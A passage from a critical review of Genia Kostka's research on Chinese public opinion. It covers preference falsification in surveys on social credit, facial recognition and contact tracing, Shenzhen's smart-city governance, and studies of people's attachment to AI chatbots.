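All of these surveys face the problem of preference falsification, in which people misstate their opinions because their real ones seem risky or unacceptable. A critic of social credit has an obvious reason to keep quiet in a survey about a government programme that monitors behaviour.

Kostka first replied, in 2018 and 2019, that half the respondents had chosen the strongest form of approval and that follow-up interviews confirmed the survey results. The interviews are weak evidence, since someone who is afraid to answer a survey honestly may be just as careful in conversation. Kostka also suspected from the start that some of the 19% who gave neutral answers had doubts they did not want to express.

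One way to estimate the problem is a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements, and the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one. They report only how many statements they agree with, so they don't reveal their opinion of any particular one. If the averages are 1.8 and 2.4, the difference of 0.6 means that about 60% agree with the sensitive statement. In the experiments in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50% to 70% did so in the list version. Other list experiments have found smaller gaps, some of only a few points. All of these experiments measured support for the government or the Party, so the gaps can't simply be subtracted from Kostka's 80%, but they make it hard to treat that figure as a precise measure of opinion.

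Some social groups may also answer more cautiously than others. A political scientist writing in China Leadership Monitor estimates that about 10% of Chinese citizens are uncomfortable revealing their attitudes to the regime in surveys. Women, rural people and those with less education leave more of these questions unanswered. If they are also more guarded when they do answer, the real difference in approval between rich and poor could be larger than Kostka measured.

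The online sample also leaves out everyone without internet access, and Kostka acknowledges that people who answer surveys on their phones for small rewards may like technology more than most. It is unclear whether the sample overstates or understates approval overall, because people who are offline tend to be both rural and old. Rural respondents were less favourable towards social credit, but older respondents were more favourable.

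By her next large experiment, Kostka was treating falsification as something to measure. In *Knowing Is Disturbing* (2025), Danqi Guo, a doctoral researcher at Freie Universität Berlin, and Kostka studied how people feel when they learn about digital surveillance and censorship. In June and July 2023 they recruited 4,507 people online in mainland China and had each read one of nine versions of a story about a character called Xiao Zhang. In some versions, the authorities record Xiao Zhang's payments, journeys and chats. In others, cameras film everybody in public places, or posts disappear from the internet. The control version mentions neither surveillance nor censorship.

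Participants then rated ten emotions they would feel in Xiao Zhang's place. Positive emotions such as happiness and security fell in all eight groups that read about digital control. The fall was almost twice as large for surveillance and censorship aimed at Xiao Zhang personally as for public cameras alone. Negative emotions rose clearly in only three groups, all of which had read about personal surveillance. The 50 interviews that Guo and Kostka had conducted in ten cities that spring fit this pattern. One interviewee thought only criminals would mind cameras, while another was disgusted that the messaging app WeChat monitored private conversations.

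Guo and Kostka estimate that the loss of positive feelings accounts for 40% to 80% of the effect on people's attitudes, and the growth of negative feelings for only 3% to 10%. These shares are less certain than the basic effects, because the researchers could randomly assign the stories but not the emotions. For example, someone may feel less secure because they have already turned against the policy.

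The 2022 and 2025 studies also differ on who reacted most. Among the students in 2019, information about repression had the largest effect on those who relied only on state media, and the researchers thought it had shocked them more. In 2023 the strongest reactions came from people in their late twenties to mid-thirties, the well educated, those who had been abroad and those who regularly followed foreign news. These people should have been the least surprised, but perhaps they were more willing to believe the information or to admit that it bothered them. Lack of knowledge is too simple an explanation for approval if better-informed people respond so strongly to a reminder.

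To detect falsification, Guo and Kostka asked about attitudes twice, once as if the respondent were Xiao Zhang and once about the government's actual policies. Answers about real life were 4.9% more positive on average. Most effects on these answers were too small to distinguish from chance, although personal surveillance lowered approval of real policies. Guo and Kostka interpret this as moderate self-censorship, but consider it possible that people talk themselves into accepting what they cannot change. The difference may also have arisen simply because most versions of the story describe something unpleasant that a respondent may never have experienced.

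Guo and Kostka do not offer the 4.9% as an estimate of the total bias, because it is the difference between two direct questions and a cautious person may hold back on both. They add that interviews can suffer from the same problem, and so withdraw much of Kostka's 2019 reply. They recommend list experiments for future work. They also think self-censorship made their measured effects too small, because people who read about surveillance may have become more careful in their answers and hidden part of their disapproval.

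## Digital government, facial recognition and AI chatbots

The survey on emotions belonged to a larger project, "Governing with Data: Local Experimentation in Authoritarian China". The European Research Council granted Kostka 1.5 million euros for it, and Freie Universität Berlin's *ERC grant* (2019) gives a five-year term from October 2020, which matches the dates in the university's profile of her.

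The project is about smart cities, whose governments use sensors, cameras and large datasets to run services such as traffic control, health care and policing. According to *Digital governance in authoritarian China*, the project's entry in the EU research database CORDIS, more than half of the world's thousand-plus smart cities are in China. Kostka set out to explain why Chinese cities govern with data in different ways, trace how digital tools enter local decisions, and assess how those tools affect citizens, businesses and the state.

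For the first of these aims, the team built a database of digital initiatives in the prefectures of Anhui, Sichuan and Zhejiang by scraping government websites and hand-coding media reports, yearbooks and other documents. According to CORDIS's *Governing with Data*, a progress report for October 2023 to March 2025, prefectures differ considerably in effort and enthusiasm, even within one province. The report does not explain why. No title in CORDIS's list of the project's publications suggests a comparison of the three provinces, and many of the articles are about citizens.

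### Plans and practice in Shenzhen

*Big Data Dreams and Reality in Shenzhen* (2021), which Kostka wrote with Jelena Große-Bley of the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science, uses semi-structured interviews and documents to examine why local governments do not always carry out national digital plans directly. Shenzhen, the technology centre next to Hong Kong, is one of China's most praised smart cities, so national plans should work smoothly there if they do anywhere.

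Große-Bley and Kostka found that long-standing bureaucratic habits and ways of managing data caused at least as much trouble as the technology. In an invented example, a district housing office and the local police each keep a register of residents, in different formats. A new city platform can't combine the two until somebody reconciles the entries and both offices agree to hand them over. Better software would help with the formats, but the offices would still have to agree to share their data.

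Once offices share their data, they may lose control of it. Große-Bley and Kostka describe a "creeping centralisation", in which districts and other lower units could become mere users of the city's platforms. In the invented example, the housing office would have to ask the city for records its own staff had entered. The new systems also bring IT companies and research institutions closer to the government's data.

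A study of one city can't establish how common these obstacles are. But Shenzhen's reputation makes the finding more informative about the rest of China, since a poorer city probably has similar offices and less money. The centralisation may be less typical, because a city government can't gather much data on a platform until the platform works.

### How far the state's digital reach extends

In a 2022 talk, Kostka extended her earlier idea of an implementation gap to these problems, which she called a "digital implementation gap". Synergy Journal's *Event Report China's Growing Digital Reach* (2022) lists a lack of funding as one cause. Beijing lets private companies share the investment, which has led to joint ventures between private and state-owned technology firms. In *Digital governance in China* (2023), Kostka also blamed flaws in digital planning, weak incentives for local officials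 and limits on participation by citizens and companies. She concluded that the top-down approach advances digitalisation, but that its coercive elements have a high social cost.

Her article with Anton Bogs, *The Expanding Digital Reach of the Chinese State*, first published in 2025, gives more weight to what the state has gained. Kostka and Bogs (2026) argue from recent cases that digital technology has increased the state's coercive capacity to make people obey, its administrative capacity to run services and apply rules, and its extractive capacity to collect taxes and other revenue. Examples in Kostka's article on digital doubters fit each kind, as the authorities use facial recognition to control Uighurs in Xinjiang, to pay pensions in Shenzhen and to catch drivers who evade motorway tolls.

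Kostka and Bogs also examine intrusiveness, or how far the state enters people's lives. They find that digital government has enabled new abuses of power, which waste resources and provoke resistance. In 2020, for example, the government of Suzhou, a city near Shanghai, promoted a "civility code" as part of the local social credit system, but dropped it within days after large protests.

Haili Li and Kostka found that most of their interviewees approved of local social credit systems but did not actively use them. Some didn't know their city had one. Others found the rewards unappealing, expected that keeping a decent score would take a lot of work, or worried about their data. Synergy Journal's account of Kostka's talk puts the participation rate at about 20%.

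A government can fall well short of its plans and still know far more about its citizens than it did ten years earlier. However, Kostka and Bogs draw on cases in which governments adopted a technology. These cases can show what officials can do with a working tool, but they are a poor guide to how often such tools work.

### Facial recognition in four countries

Facial recognition software matches a face in a picture or video to a person's identity. In August and September 2019, Kostka, with Léa Steinacker and Miriam Meckel of the University of St. Gallen, surveyed attitudes to it in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. They recruited 6,633 people through apps and websites, as in the social credit survey. *Between security and convenience* (Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel, 2021) analyses the answers of 6,099 of them, leaving out the 8% who had never heard of the technology.

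| | China | Germany | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in the analysis | 1,628 | 1,538 | 1,524 | 1,409 |
| Accept facial recognition in general | 67% | 38% | 50% | 48% |
| Neutral | 25% | 31% | 28% | 28% |
| Oppose it | 9% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Accept private use | 71% | 33% | 50% | 52% |
| Accept government use | 51% | 38% | 42% | 37% |
| Accept the central government as provider | 60% | 37% | 47% | 35% |
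| Accept private companies as providers | 17% | 15% | 20% | 30% |

China's lead in acceptance of facial recognition depends heavily on the question. General acceptance was 29 points higher in China than in Germany, but acceptance of government use was only 13 points higher. The lead over the UK was 17 points for general acceptance and 9 for government use. More than 78% of the Chinese respondents knew facial recognition from smartphones, so many of them may have been thinking of unlocking a phone when they answered the general question.

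Respondents also seemed unsure who supplies the technology. Few wanted private companies to provide it, but Kostka and colleagues point out that almost all state surveillance technology involves a private company.

Kostka and colleagues conclude that people in all four countries associate facial recognition mainly with convenience and security, and less with surveillance and control. The answers don't fully support this, because a majority of respondents did expect it to increase surveillance. The statistical analysis supports a narrower claim, that people in every country were more accepting if they expected more efficiency and security, and less accepting if they expected privacy violations. Expecting more surveillance went with lower acceptance in China and, oddly, with higher acceptance in Germany, but made no clear difference in the other two countries.

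Some respondents misunderstood the subject. A fifth of the Germans said they had seen facial recognition in streets and railway stations, but they had probably seen ordinary cameras, since only one station, Berlin Südkreuz, had tried it by then. In China, preference falsification may also have raised the figures, as in the social credit survey.

People may also say they accept a technology because they have given up objecting. In Freie Universität Berlin's *Digital Surveillance and Authoritarian States* (2023), Kostka says that many Chinese people have resigned themselves to facial recognition in public places. Early findings in CORDIS from the 50 interviews on emotions describe a similar response to censorship. Anger, sadness and disappointment usually faded into resignation without leading to political action. A resigned person could easily choose "neither oppose nor accept" or "somewhat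 accept" on a survey's five-point scale.

The three researchers added semi-structured interviews for a second article, *Under big brother's watchful eye* (2022), which focuses on government use of facial recognition in public. Acceptance again differed between the four countries, and the researchers end by calling on policymakers to urgently address a "regulatory vacuum".

### Digital doubters

Most of this research was about why people approve. In 2023 Kostka studied people who don't, whom she called digital doubters. She combined the social credit and facial recognition surveys with a June 2020 survey on COVID-19 contact-tracing apps. That survey covered 2,201 people in China, 2,083 in Germany and 2,180 in the United States. The German and American apps were voluntary, but Chinese residents could hardly avoid theirs, the Health Code, because places such as shopping malls admitted only people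 with a green code.

Kostka defines strong doubters as people who somewhat or strongly oppose a technology. Her wider category of digital doubters also includes people who gave a neutral answer, since Chinese respondents with doubts may prefer to sound neutral. The article's best-known figures count only strong doubters, who make up as much as 10% of respondents in China, about 20% in the UK and the US, and 30% in Germany. With neutral answers included, the shares for facial recognition rise to 34% in China and to a majority in the UK (53%), the US (56%) and Germany (63%).

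The 10% figure for China applies only to facial recognition, which 9% opposed. About 2% of Chinese respondents opposed the Health Code, while 27% of respondents in Germany and 22% in the United States opposed their own countries' apps. Hardly any Chinese respondents had opposed social credit. Kostka suggests that a face scan is a more visible intrusion than a local government's collection of personal data, and that the pandemic gave the Health Code a public health justification. But the surveys took place in three different years, and she acknowledges that the results for the three technologies are not directly comparable.

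Each survey also had its own sample, so the data can't show whether the same people doubt several technologies. There may be a type of person who distrusts digital tools in general, but testing this would require asking the same people about each technology. Kostka recommends a single larger survey.

She tested whether doubters fail to see the benefits of a technology or worry about its risks. Strong doubters differed from others mainly in not believing the technologies brought convenience, efficiency or security. Privacy worries were also a factor, and people who trusted their government less were more likely to be doubters. The direction of cause and effect is unclear, since someone who already distrusts the government has a reason to dismiss its promises of security.

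### Privacy and chatbots

Survey questions about privacy are hard to interpret if people in different countries mean different things by the word. PRIVACY-China, a project running from 2024 to 2027, examines what privacy means in China. Kostka leads it with Rachel Murphy of the University of Oxford and Ang Gao of the University for the Creative Arts, and the Volkswagen Foundation is funding it with close to 500,000 euros. The three researchers are combining online stories, posts and diaries with interviews and survey experiments. Freie Universität Berlin's *Privacy in China* also mentions a documentary film.

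Freie Universität Berlin lists two 2026 articles on AI chatbots by Kostka and Hui Zhou among the project's publications. *When Politics Shape Technology Adoption* is about why people accept a particular chatbot, and *Emotional Attachment to AI Chatbots* is about why some become attached to one. Both use a survey in Germany, the United States, China and South Africa. According to the university's *From Virtual Assistants to Intimate Partners*, data collection was nearly complete when Zhou presented the work at a Berlin workshop on 15 July 2025.

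*Chatbot Adoption*, Freie Universität Berlin's announcement of a later talk, reports over 8,000 survey responses, but the attachment article uses 7,027. The larger number most likely includes everyone who answered. People who have never used a chatbot would add little to a study of attachment, and researchers normally also remove careless or incomplete answers. Kostka, Steinacker and Meckel similarly excluded people who had not heard of facial recognition.

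Kostka described the main result on chatbot acceptance in *How AI Is Reshaping Global Politics*, a December 2025 interview published by SCRIPTS, a Berlin research cluster on challenges to liberal political ideas. People tended to accept chatbots from countries they viewed favourably. Acceptance also depended on the chatbots' usefulness and the influence of other people. Respondents called privacy important, but it was less closely linked to whether they actually used a chatbot.

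Kostka and Zhou concentrated on the American chatbot ChatGPT and the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, which differ in many other ways, including their features and how well known they are. People may avoid DeepSeek because they dislike China, but they may also come to think better of China because they enjoy using DeepSeek. An experiment could separate these possibilities by showing everyone the same chatbot and randomly changing the country on the label.

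Kostka and Zhou measured attachment by asking people about their own behaviour and feelings. osna.fm's *Chatbot Bonds* reports that 60% used polite language with a chatbot and 35% missed it after a period without contact. Among users of social chatbots such as Replika, which are designed for companionship, 48% reported feelings of friendship. About 21% named a chatbot as their first choice for sharing secrets, according to Silicon Canals. Kostka concludes that around one-third developed some form of attachment. She can't be counting politeness alone as attachment, because the share would then be at least 60%. Politeness is weak evidence of attachment anyway, since many people may type "please" out of habit.

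Feeling emotionally supported was the strongest predictor of attachment to chatbots. Some 57% valued being able to talk without judgement, 68% felt a sense of privacy, and 40% said that chatbots made them less lonely. People with larger social networks tended to be more attached, although Kostka and Zhou had expected the opposite.

These correlations can't show what causes attachment. Support may create it, or people who are already attached may describe the same replies as more supportive. Attachment was also strongly associated with signs of dependence, but heavy use could produce both. The survey asked people only once, so it can't show which came first. Repeated surveys of the same users would help.

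### Views on AI

In the same interview, Kostka argued that technologies are not neutral and can strengthen a liberal system by promoting transparency or participation, or stabilise an authoritarian one by making surveillance more efficient. Her studies support this at least in showing that governments can use similar tools very differently. Contact tracing, for example, was voluntary in Germany but in practice compulsory in China. In the chatbot survey, users' political attitudes were also associated with their choice of technology.

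Kostka also told SCRIPTS that China systematically uses digital technology for control and stability, and that this strengthens the regime's legitimacy. Her article with Bogs supports the first claim, though Shenzhen's difficulties suggest that the practice is less systematic than the plans. The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Kostka's surveys found that people who trust the government are more likely to accept its technology, but this doesn't show that the technology creates trust. In her 2023 experiment with Guo, reading about personal surveillance lowered approval of the government's policies.

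Kostka sees speed as the main political problem that AI poses. She thinks democratic governments need to regulate AI quickly while leaving room for innovation. In her view, autocracies are often faster, but open debate and transparency may make democracies more resilient in the long run. These are political judgements, not survey findings. The surveys measured citizens' opinions and did not compare how fast governments regulate or how their rules affect innovation.

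Her own articles also contain examples of democracies acting quickly. The EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, three years before China introduced its Personal Information Protection Law. In 2020 the American city of Portland banned the use of facial recognition by its police, other city departments, and private businesses such as hotels and restaurants.
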